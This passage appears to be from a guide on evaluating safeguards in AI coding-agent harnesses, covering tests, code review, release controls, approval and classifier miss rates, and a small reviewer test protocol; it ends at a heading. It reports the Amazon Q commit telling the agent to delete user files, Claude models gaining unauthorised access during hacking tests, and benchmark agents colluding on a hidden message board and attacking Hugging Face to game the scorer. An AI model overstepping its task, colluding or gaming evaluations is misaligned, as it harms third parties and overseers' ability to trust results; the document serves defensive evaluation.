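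A framework's defaults show what its maker provides to a builder who changes nothing. Many builders will change nothing, so a maker that chooses a permissive default accepts some risk on their behalf. The reviewer should check whether a stricter setting exists, how much work it takes to use, and whether the documentation warns about the default. Criticism of the default is stronger if the maker's own examples for real-world use keep the permissive setting. None of this shows how the maker protects its own finished products or staff.

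Pi falls between a framework and a finished product. Like a framework, it has a small core that its developers expect users to extend, and it includes an example extension of about 80 lines that asks for confirmation before dangerous commands. But people can also install Pi and use it immediately as a finished product, in which case it runs everything by default. A fair review would describe both the extensible design and this default.

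Safeguards can also come from software that runs the harness. Omnigent, an open-source program from Databricks, runs other companies' harnesses and applies common policies to them. It puts Claude Code inside Omnigent's own sandbox but lets Codex use OpenAI's. A statement such as "our Claude Code agents are isolated" may therefore be true only because of Omnigent, and would then not be evidence about Anthropic.

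### Copying between vendors

When several developers have the same safeguard, some may have copied it rather than studied the danger and reached the same answer themselves. In their comparison of April and July versions, Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex had adopted the names of Claude Code's hook events almost word for word. OpenAI also added a tool that imports a user's Claude Code sessions and offers to convert their settings.

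These changes make it easier for Claude Code's users to switch to Codex, so the shared names mainly suggest competition. OpenAI may also have decided that hooks were valuable for safety, but the names don't show that.

Other developers openly acknowledge borrowing. Comments in the Hermes code credit Codex for the idea of letting a model approve commands and OpenCode for the method of matching edits. OpenCode in turn credits Cline and Gemini CLI. Plan mode spread from two of the four model companies to all four between April and July. If the later two added it because their rivals had it, the four examples represent fewer than four independent judgments.

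Barbaste and colleagues inconsistently describe the four companies' harnesses as "built independently" in one passage and document the copying elsewhere. They also note how closely all the harnesses match design advice that Anthropic published between 2024 and 2025. They are right to leave open whether this match comes from Anthropic's influence or from shared experience, because they interviewed nobody at the companies.

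Their comparison used only the March source for Claude Code, so it could show other harnesses adopting Claude Code's features but not whether Anthropic had since adopted any of theirs. Claude Code will tend to look like the original in such a study, even if the borrowing went both ways.

The dates can mislead too. Barbaste and colleagues list model-based approval among the features that spread between April and July, in this case from Claude Code to Codex, whose automatic reviewer is named Guardian in the code. But Rombaut had already described Guardian in April, in a version that scored each action's risk from 0 to 100 and blocked any action scoring above 80. OpenAI had therefore built it within weeks of Anthropic announcing auto mode in March, or earlier. The two companies could have had the idea independently, and a reviewer would need better evidence to claim that OpenAI copied it, such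 as a comment in the code or a statement from the developers.

A copied safeguard can protect users as well as an original one, but its origin matters when a reviewer wants to infer what the developer was thinking. Unusual details are more useful for this than shared features. Codex lets whoever writes a permission rule include examples of commands that the rule should and shouldn't match, and checks them when it loads the rule. Hermes reads the setting that turns approvals off only once, at startup, so that hostile instructions can't change it during a session. Each detail addresses a specific way a safeguard could fail, which is reasonable evidence that someone on the project had thought about that failure, although a developer can also copy a detail without giving credit.

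## Reading the tests, change history and security record

Whenever Codex loads a permission rule, it checks example commands, which are a small kind of test. Most tests are in separate files that users never run. A repository also holds other material that users rarely see, such as the change history, reviewers' comments, release scripts and security notices. A reviewer can use this material to judge how a developer maintains its safeguards, which the code of one version can't show.

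### Tests of the safety rules

A reviewer can start with one safety rule, such as "deny rules take priority over allow rules", and search the test files for it. The most useful test is one that fails if someone removes the rule. To check for one, the reviewer can delete the rule in a private copy of the code and run the tests. If they still pass, a later change could break the rule without anyone noticing. The reviewer should also check whether the project runs its tests on every proposed change, and whether a failure blocks the change. On GitHub, the scripts that run the tests are usually in the `.github/workflows` folder.

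A reviewer can learn from a developer's tests only when the developer publishes them. Bundlers normally leave tests out, so a reviewer who finds none in the leaked Claude Code source has learned very little about how Anthropic tests it.

In *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 39 Python frameworks and 439 Python applications that use them. They extracted about 127,000 test functions, each of which checks one behaviour, and classified a random sample of 759 by hand. Developers mostly tested the parts that give the same answer every time. Tools and similar components accounted for 30% of the tests in frameworks and 39% in applications. Only about 1% of the tests checked a prompt, and about 5% checked the model's own part in planning.

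Hasan and colleagues call the lack of prompt tests a blind spot, because a prompt that used to work may stop working when a company updates its model. The 1% figure is rough, since it represents only about four tests in each of the two samples. It would also miss developers who check prompts by running the whole agent on a set of tasks, because the study counted functions that follow Python's naming convention for tests.

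Many developers seem to run such checks. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects as they stood in May 2026. About half had evaluations, benchmarks or similar material, 87% had ordinary tests, and 61% had security or safety tests. Only eight projects (5%) had tests for prompt injection, in which hostile text in a web page or file steers the agent, or for similar attacks. Dai and colleagues warn that they recorded whether tests existed, not whether the safeguards worked.

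### How good the tests are

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured the quality of the tests in ten popular agents. They concentrated on the code that handles the model's output, which includes most of the decisions about what the agent may do. For each agent, they recorded how many lines of this code the tests ran. They also planted small faults in it and counted how many the tests caught:

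mutation score = planted faults that make a test fail ÷ all planted faults

The two measures can differ a lot. Suppose a fault makes an allow rule override a deny rule. A test that runs this code but never checks that the action was blocked will still pass. On average, the tests ran 44% of the lines and caught 34% of the faults. The table shows six of the ten agents.

| Agent | Tests | Lines run | Planted faults caught |
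|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 2,646 | 55% | 42% |
| OpenClaw | 2,352 | 57% | 53% |
| Kimi Code | 595 | 93% | 71% |
| Roo Code | 549 | 68% | 61% |
| Aider | 489 | 54% | 35% |
| SWE-agent | 90 | 45% | 24% |

OpenHands has more than four times as many tests as Kimi Code but caught far fewer of the faults, so the number of tests is a poor guide to their quality. Xiong and colleagues credit Kimi Code's result to reusable tools that help its developers simulate a model's replies realistically.

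Code that enforces a policy was better tested than most, with tests covering every outcome for half of the 30 decisions sampled. For decisions about recovering from errors, tests covered every outcome in only 9 of 51 cases. Some of the code that determines whether a failed permission check blocks an action probably belongs to this error-recovery group, so a reviewer should read it with particular care. The gaps in testing also hid bugs. Automatically generated tests found 122, of which 88 were previously unknown.

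All ten agents' tests rely heavily on fake model replies. This is sensible because a real model may answer differently each time. With fake replies, though, even a perfect mutation score would show only that the harness responds correctly to the requests in the tests, not how often a real model makes harmful requests.

### Change history and code review

On GitHub, a developer usually proposes a change in a pull request, where colleagues can comment before someone merges it into the main code. To study a safeguard, a reviewer can list every commit that changed its file and open the pull request behind each one. They should note who wrote the change, who approved it, what they discussed, and whether the tests changed too. A fix that comes with a new test and a link to the original bug is good evidence of careful maintenance. If someone approves 2,000 lines of new code a minute after they were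 proposed, the approval does little to show that anyone read them.

The public history can be incomplete because many projects "squash" pull requests, combining all the commits in each into one. Suppose a developer adds a permission check, finds that it fails open, and repairs it the next day. After squashing, the main history contains one commit that adds a working check. The original commits may still be available in the pull request, so the reviewer should look there before concluding that the first version worked.

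Change history is harder to interpret when a company writes its code in a private repository and copies it to a public one, often through an automated account. The public copy may show large commits with no discussion or approval, even if several employees reviewed each change internally. An outside reviewer can accurately report only that the public record doesn't show how the company reviews its code, because the missing approvals don't establish whether internal reviews took place.

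Commit dates can be unreliable because Git takes them from the author's computer, and the author can change them. The date on which a package registry received a version is better evidence of when users could get a fix.

### Release controls and the Amazon Q incident

Reviewing code protects users only if the released program comes from the reviewed code. A reviewer should therefore read the release scripts and check which people and automated accounts can publish a version, what permissions they have, and whether releases need approval. The packaging error that exposed Claude Code's source happened during the release process.

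Amazon had a more serious failure in July 2025. It develops the VS Code extension for its coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, in a public repository. An outsider obtained an access token from the project's automated build system and used it to add a commit with instructions for the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon's release process then sent the commit to users in version 1.84.0.

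According to Amazon's security bulletin, the token had broader permissions than it should have. Amazon also reported that the malicious code failed to run because of a syntax error and that it changed no customer's systems. Amazon withdrew the version and released 1.85.0.

Someone who had read only the extension's product code a week earlier would have had no reason to expect this, because the weakness was in the build configuration and in a release process that let an unauthorised commit reach users. The incident is strong evidence about how Amazon released this extension in July 2025. The attacker's mistake made the malicious code fail before it could test the agent's own permission checks, so the incident is weak evidence about those checks, and Amazon deserves no credit for the lack of damage.

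### Whether good practices predict fewer vulnerabilities

OpenSSF Scorecard, an automated tool from the Open Source Security Foundation, rates a GitHub repository from 0 to 10 on up to 18 practices and combines the results into an overall score. Some of its checks are crude. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) reported that the security policy check looked for a file named `SECURITY.md`. The code review check looked for required approvals or, if it found none, for signs that someone other than the author had approved or merged recent changes. A mirrored repository could easily fail the code review check even if the company reviews everything in private.

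Zahan and colleagues compared Scorecard ratings with the number of reported vulnerabilities in 2,422 packages from npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python. Contrary to their expectation, better-rated packages had more reported vulnerabilities, about 0.5 more for each extra point in the overall score. The individual practices explained at most 12% of the variation in reported vulnerabilities between packages.

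One explanation in the study is that heavily used packages attract more testing and attacks, so people find more of their flaws. The study's design also matters. It included only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, so a well-run package with none couldn't count in favour of good practices. It also compared a package's current practices with every vulnerability in its history, so a developer that improved after a bad year would appear to have both good practices and many flaws.

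Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, tried to correct these problems. They studied about 147,000 npm packages and counted only open vulnerabilities, including those in each package's dependencies (other software it relies on). They also accounted for age, size and popularity. This time, packages with higher overall scores had fewer open vulnerabilities. However, Scorecard's overall score normally includes a check for open vulnerabilities, so part of this association may come from that check unless the researchers removed it.

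The results for particular practices were mixed. Packages that scored well on code review had more open vulnerabilities, even after Zahan and Williams matched them with similar packages. They suggest this is because code review helps people find flaws. That is possible, but many of the flaws were in dependencies, whose code the project's own reviewers may never read. An unmeasured difference between the projects could also explain the result.

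Sonatype's *Open Source Security Practices* is more positive and calls the checks "highly predictive" of whether a project has known vulnerabilities. Sonatype sells software security tools. The predictions could also be accurate partly because well-run, popular projects get more reports, so they don't establish that the practices reduce the number of flaws.

None of these studies looked specifically at agent harnesses, and Scorecard doesn't test whether a permission rule works. A high score is reasonable evidence that a project follows some ordinary security practices, but only weak evidence that its agent is safe.

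### Counting flaws and timing repairs

The number of reported flaws depends on how hard people look and what the developer publishes, as well as on the quality of the code:

reported flaws = flaws in the code × share that people find and publish

Suppose one harness has 50 flaws and people find and publish 40% of them, while another has 200 flaws but gets so little attention that only 5% become public. The first then has 20 published flaws and the second has 10, so a reviewer who judged by these counts would wrongly conclude that the second has fewer flaws overall.

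Reading what happened after each report is more useful. Anthropic publishes security advisories for Claude Code on GitHub, which list the affected versions, the fixed version and a severity rating. Two of them concern the startup problem described earlier, where a project could act before the user had said whether they trusted it. Anthropic fixed one flaw in version 1.0.111 and the other in version 2.0.65, and published the advisories in October 2025 and January 2026.

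These advisories are evidence that Anthropic repaired the flaws and disclosed them, but they also show that a similar problem remained after the first repair. Anthropic may have fixed one route without reconsidering the whole startup sequence, or researchers may have searched that part of the program more closely once the first flaw was public. Outsiders can't read Anthropic's fix to settle the question, though they often could with Codex.

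To measure the time to repair, a reviewer needs the date the developer learned of the flaw and the date it released the fix:

time to repair = release date of the fixed version − date of the report to the developer

The researcher who found the flaw may have published the date they reported it, and the package registry has the release date of the fix. The advisory's publication date is not a good substitute for either, because developers often wait to publish until many users have updated. A reviewer should also list any flaws that are still open. The average repair time covers only repaired flaws, so a developer that fixes easy problems quickly and ignores hard ones could appear very fast.

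### How UK reviewers examined Huawei's source code

The UK government had much better access when it arranged for specialists to inspect the source code of Huawei, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker. The inspection centre opened in November 2010, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* describes its staff as security experts independent of the company. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired its oversight board.

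The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence. One version of a product contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions, along with 304 partial copies. So many copies suggest that Huawei wasn't managing the library properly, because it would have to fix an OpenSSL flaw in every affected copy and could easily miss some.

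Reviewers also counted more than 600 calls to unsafe memory-copying functions, about 11% of all memory-copying calls in the code they examined. These functions can write past the end of the space set aside for the data, which attackers can sometimes exploit. Dark Reading's *UK Watchdog Criticizes Huawei for Lax Software Security, Development* (2019) adds that Huawei suppressed warnings from security tools. Hundreds of unsafe calls, together with suppressed warnings, are much better evidence of how the organisation works than a single unsafe call, which could be one programmer's mistake. A reviewer of an agent harness can look for the same pattern in disabled tests and silenced warnings.

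The centre also had trouble confirming that the source code matched the equipment, which it checked by building the program and comparing it with the shipped version. Capacity Media reports a "failure to reproduce builds" among the problems in the four products that the centre studied in depth. Without a match, the equipment in use might lack flaws found in the source and contain others that no reviewer had seen. The failure also pointed to a weakness in Huawei's engineering, because a company should be able to show which source code produced its product.

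The 2019 report stated that the NCSC did not believe the defects in Huawei's code were "a result of Chinese state interference". The defects were common mistakes spread across a large amount of code, which suggested poor engineering, since a state that wanted secret access might need only one well-hidden flaw. But a deliberate flaw can look exactly like an accidental one, so the code alone could not rule out hostile intent. Either way, the defects were serious because any attacker who found them might be able to use them.

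Huawei (2019) went further than the report when it announced that the report "confirms that so-called 'backdoors' in Huawei technology do not exist". The NCSC had only given its view on what caused the defects that reviewers found. The reviewers could not have proved that the equipment contained no backdoor, because they struggled to match the source code to the shipped software.

Huawei had already promised to improve. Its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) pointed to a programme to transform its software engineering, which its founder had explained to employees in December 2018. The board wanted sustained evidence of improvement across several versions and products. Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report* describes the next review, which covered 2019. The board still found concerning problems in how Huawei developed software,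 and could give only limited assurance that the UK was managing the long-term security risks.

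## Measuring whether the safeguards work

A developer can carefully test, review and repair a safeguard that still lets most harmful actions through. The code for Claude Code's approval prompt, for example, does what it should. The harness stops, displays the command and waits for an answer. Whether that prevents any harm depends on how carefully people read the prompt, which nobody can learn from the code.

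A reviewer who wants to know whether Claude Code became safer when the approval classifier replaced the user by default needs measurements of both.

### What approval rates leave out

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. Neither figure measures how many harmful actions got through.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts concern harmful actions. A careful user rejects those 10 and another 20 that are harmless but that they dislike. A careless user rejects 30 harmless actions and approves all 10 harmful ones. Both approve 97% of the prompts, but the careful user's false-negative rate is 0% and the careless user's is 100%.

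A permission prompt also can't protect users who have turned it off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Similarly, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff had told Codex to allow every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

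Some approval prompts don't give even an attentive user enough information to make a decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A command that runs a project's setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it is also approving whatever the script contains.

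Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, of whom 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. It was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who knew of none (43%). These results are self-reported and come from an unrepresentative sample, so they can't supply a false-negative rate, but they are a reason to doubt that warnings in a product's documentation make users read the approval prompts.

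### Anthropic's first figures for the classifier

When Anthropic described auto mode in March, it published results for three sets of actions. The last column is calculated from Anthropic's figures, as explained below.

| Set of actions | Size | Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
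| Real overeager actions | 52 | Harmful actions missed | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Harmful actions missed | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |

The first result is a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that a safeguard blocks. The other two are false-negative rates. An action is overeager when the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by deleting remote branches.

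Anthropic called 17% "the honest number", and it is the most informative of the three because the actions came from real work. But the 52 actions were ones that an employee had refused or that were flagged afterwards, so the set excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed. If those are also harder for a classifier to recognise, the true rate is higher than 17%.

The classifier has two stages, and the second reduces protection in exchange for fewer false alarms. The first stage is a quick filter that missed only 6.6% of overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. The second stage reviews only the actions the first has flagged, so it can only let more actions through. It cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic chose this balance because constant false alarms would make the product hard to use. The choice is reasonable, but without these measurements a reviewer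 could easily assume that the second stage adds protection.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as broader permission than it was.

Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer for Codex denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager cases, a false-negative rate of 9.7%. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 17% for Anthropic's classifier, because OpenAI generated its cases and Anthropic collected its 52 from real sessions. OpenAI also reports that its reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This shows that the reviewer rarely interrupts people over things they would accept. It is weaker evidence that those approvals were right, since users may have approved the requests without reading them.

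### How uncertain the 17% is

Anthropic gives a percentage without a count, but 9 misses in 52 is the only whole number that fits. (The first stage's 6.6% fits no whole number out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs, in which case 9 is approximate.) The Wilson method, a standard way to find the range of true rates compatible with a small sample, uses this formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

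Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of actions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 9/52 = 0.173 and n = 52:

(0.210 ± 0.109) ÷ 1.074 = 0.094 to 0.297

The true miss rate for actions like these could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. If a later version missed 6 of 52 new actions (12%), a reviewer would have no good reason to say it had improved.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. The calculation assumes that the 52 overeager actions were randomly selected from all those that agents attempt. They were not, and no formula can correct for that.

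### The experiment behind the new default

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Users who had pinned a different default kept it. The main evidence for the change was an experiment that compared people directly with the classifier.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment, and knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester answered. Anthropic then compared each answer with the classifier's decision on the same command. It published the totals and the number of disagreements in each direction, and the other two cells follow by subtraction:

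| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

On the August evidence, the classifier was a much stronger safeguard than human approval. Someone reading the March source code could easily have ranked them the other way round by assuming that users were careful. Anthropic wrote in March that for anyone "manually approving every action carefully", the classifier was "arguably a regression".

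The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second check. They blocked 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16. The testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, which is the problem of overlap between layers discussed in an earlier section.

### Limits of the experiment

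With more than a thousand testers, chance is a minor concern. The 95% intervals are about 12% to 16% for people and 87% to 91% for the classifier. The classifier's interval may be too narrow, however, because Anthropic doesn't state how many different commands it used. If many testers saw the same few commands, the classifier's result depends on those few.

The testers were probably less careful than people at work, because they had no project of their own to lose and were paid to complete a session. But the command was clearly dangerous, which should have made it easier for both the testers and the classifier to catch than an ordinary overeager action. The classifier's 89% is therefore not a better estimate of the rate that Anthropic had put at 83% in March. The experiment also has no figure for false alarms. Anthropic designed, paid for and published it, and had a commercial reason to want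 longer sessions with fewer interruptions.

Willison accepted that the classifier was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it still let 11% through and asked for more independent confirmation. His reading is fair. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these limits are unlikely to reverse it for typical users facing obvious dangers. The experiment is weak evidence about a specialist checking one change to a production system, and Anthropic still recommends that people review such changes themselves.

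The rate at which people block an agent's overreaching actions can differ widely between studies. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people with no software background to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those 7, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. They saw only 18 prompts, with plain descriptions such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass". But some of the 7 actions were mild enough that a sensible person might welcome them, so approving one wasn't always a mistake.

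For another group of 44 people, a model screened the actions and referred only the doubtful ones. It referred all seven actions it was meant to catch, but people then approved 46% of them. When a classifier refers doubtful actions to a user, the safeguard also depends on the user's decision, so a reviewer should measure the two together.

### Other evidence for the change

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm and for whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

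Unlike the experiment, this evidence comes from real work, but the comparison is less reliable. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different jobs. The percentages also depend on which sessions were flagged. If the flagging system picked up more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would fall even if the classifier prevented nothing.

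The company also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but this gives only limited support for the classifier because the average success rate without it, in bypass mode, was just 0.09%. The models themselves resisted almost every attack, which left very little for auto mode to stop. In the same evaluation, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the automatic reviewer. Codex had the worse final result, but its reviewer made a much larger measurable difference. Judging a safeguard requires comparing results with and without it, though a customer may care only about the final result.

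### Why another test found far more misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous operations tasks and found a false-negative rate of 81.0%. This is higher than Anthropic's 17% because the two evaluations used different samples, labelled actions differently and counted different actions.

Anthropic took its 52 actions from employees' real sessions, and the ones it labeled harmful were those that an employee had refused or that were flagged later. Ji and colleagues instead wrote 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, extent or risk was not, and assessed the 253 actions that followed. A Claude Opus model judged each of these actions against the intended scope, and people checked its judgments, according to Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human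 Review?*

Ji and colleagues also counted 93 edits to project files, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. Of the 142 harmful actions in the test, 115 (81.0%) went ahead, and the published rates imply that 51 of those were such edits. The classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful actions that reached it, so the 81.0% is the miss rate for auto mode as a whole on these tasks. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figure to the workload and don't see a contradiction. A reviewer who quotes either percentage should say which actions it covers.

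### Designs worth borrowing

Several 2026 benchmarks address problems that a reviewer will also meet in a smaller test. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tasks with a safeguard on and then off, ten times each, with everything else fixed. Ordinary code, not a model, checked separately whether the agent had finished its task and whether the harm had occurred. Letting the agent act without any approval raised the success rate of attacks from 29.2% to 95.6%. (When approval was required, a second model answered the permission requests, so 29.2% is not a measure of human approval.) Blocking network access cut the success rate of attacks from 57.1% to 0.8%, but the agents also passed 24.5 percentage points fewer of the checks on their real work, a loss that measuring attacks alone would have missed.

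Zhu and colleagues surveyed 40 harnesses and found that users had to switch on about half of the confirmed safeguards themselves. A test with a safeguard switched on may therefore measure a configuration that few people use.

A test of a safeguard needs harmless cases that resemble the harmful ones, because otherwise a safeguard that blocks everything would get a perfect score. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 102 dangerous tasks with a "safe twin" that has the same request and the same command, and differs only in the code behind the command. One version of the paper's approver, which read the full conversation but could not see what a command would do, wrongly blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When it could first observe the command's effects in an isolated copy of the project, it blocked 1.0%, and harm in the dangerous tasks fell from 17.6% to 7.8%. The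 study also includes auto mode, but with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so its auto mode results don't describe the product that Anthropic ships.

In *Permission Denied* (August 2026), Davidovich, Amar and colleagues measured how enforced limits affect agents' success rate and cost per task. They ran twelve fixed-version combinations of model and harness on 89 tasks under three levels of restriction: none, no administrator rights, and tight combined limits on network, files and privileges. Each combination had three valid trials per task at each level. The strictest level reduced success by up to 18.3 percentage points and raised the cost per task by up to 167.3%.

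Davidovich and colleagues took two precautions that would improve almost any test of a safeguard. Before each run, they used probes to confirm that every restriction was active and that permitted operations still worked, and they discarded any run that failed this check. They also audited the graders. On one task, the original grader recorded 0% success under the strictest policy because it looked for a tool in one exact folder. The corrected grader recorded 80.6%. The researchers state that they measured how much the restrictions reduced performance, "not their effectiveness as security", so a small loss of performance in their results doesn't mean that a harness is safe.

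### A small test a reviewer can run

A reviewer with one computer can't match these studies, but can test a specific claim about a specific version of a harness. The test below checks whether the harness stops an agent from deleting shared work that the user didn't clearly ask it to delete.

1. Set up a disposable machine or container with a practice repository and a second repository that plays the part of the shared server. Use no real passwords, customer data or outside network connections beyond the model provider.
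2. Choose harmless stand-ins for harmful actions. Deleting a practice branch can stand in for deleting a colleague's work, and copying a made-up "secret" to another folder outside the project can stand in for a data leak. Give everything realistic names, because a classifier may quite properly allow the deletion of a branch called `test-delete-me`.
3. Write a safe twin for each case. If the harmful case is a vague request to tidy up, the twin is a request that names the remote branch and asks the agent to delete it.
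4. Before running anything, write down which actions the safeguard should stop and why. Ask a second person to label them independently, and drop any on which the two disagree.
5. Fix the harness version, the model, the permission mode and all settings, and save copies. Turn off automatic updates. Confirm with one obvious case that the safeguard is active.
6. Run each case several times from a fresh copy, with the safeguard on and with it off.
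7. Judge each run by whether the branch or file is still there. The agent's own report of what it did is not enough.

Testers can easily overlook the harness version. Soldani (2026) checked *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* against Claude Code 2.1.241 on 23 August and 2.1.322 on 12 November, so the last part of the version number rose by 81 in 81 days. A test that runs for two weeks with automatic updates on could mix a dozen versions.

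Runs in which the agent never attempts the harmful action don't test the safeguard, so the reviewer should leave them out of the false-negative rate and report their number separately. The runs with the safeguard off show how often the agent takes the action when nothing stops it.

Suppose the agent attempts 40 harmful actions and 40 harmless twins, with these results:

| Measure | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
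|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions let through | 6 of 40 | 15% | 7% to 29% |
| Harmless actions blocked | 2 of 40 | 5% | 1% to 17% |

A fair report would be "In version X, with settings Y, the safeguard missed 6 of 40 attempts to delete shared work (95% interval 7% to 29%)." It would be wrong to write that the harness "misses 15% of harmful actions", since the test covered one kind of action. Even with no misses in 40 attempts, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs up to about 9%. Telling a 10% miss rate from a 20% one with reasonable confidence takes about 200 attempts for each safeguard.

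The intervals also assume that the attempts are independent, but repeated runs of the same case are not, because a safeguard that gets a case wrong once will probably get it wrong again. Forty different cases therefore provide much more information than four cases run ten times each. A reviewer who has only a few cases should report the results for each one separately.

This procedure works for classifiers, permission rules and sandboxes. It doesn't work for approval prompts if the reviewer answers them, because someone who is waiting for a dangerous command will notice it. To measure human approval, the reviewer needs participants who agree to join a study without knowing which prompt matters and who learn its purpose afterwards. If any test exposes a serious weakness, the reviewer should send the exact cases privately to the developer and publish only the rates.

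## What public code leaves out about work inside the company

The test with practice branches shows how a harness behaves on the reviewer's own computer. The developer's staff may run the same program with different settings, and its research systems may not use it at all. A product's code therefore helps very little in answering the fifth of the six questions about a safeguard, which was whether the developer uses the safeguard in its own work.

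Some of the most serious risks may arise inside the company. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), an assessment of catastrophic risks, Anthropic argues that misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions, are less likely to cause a catastrophe when customers use them than when the company uses them internally. If so, a review of Claude Code covers the less dangerous of the two settings.

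### How internal systems differ from the product

A company uses its models internally before releasing them, and it never releases some of them. Anthropic's risk report covers an internal model called only "Model 2". No outsider could have tested how Claude Code's permission rules worked with that model.

Staff also switch off safeguards on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to released models, which is standard for tests of what a model can do. Without those safeguards,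 much more depended on keeping the test environment isolated from the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour. A reader of Claude Code's source could not have learned about the network settings of a partner's test environment.

Public code also leaves out much of the monitoring, which runs on servers after the agent has acted. Anthropic's risk report has separate sections on monitoring internal use, on sandboxes for training and evaluation, and on sandboxes and blocking classifiers for agents that staff use. Readers can't learn how any of these work from a customer's copy of Claude Code. A blog post on the same document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons.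 Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI to investigate. They published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

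OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known software flaw. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from each other. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given one began looking for ways to cheat. Some noticed traces of other agents in a service they all shared, and set up a message board there.

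About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and took part anyway.

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, and only secondarily, if at all, to steal the answers. They already had a way to produce the answers but believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

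### What follows about Codex

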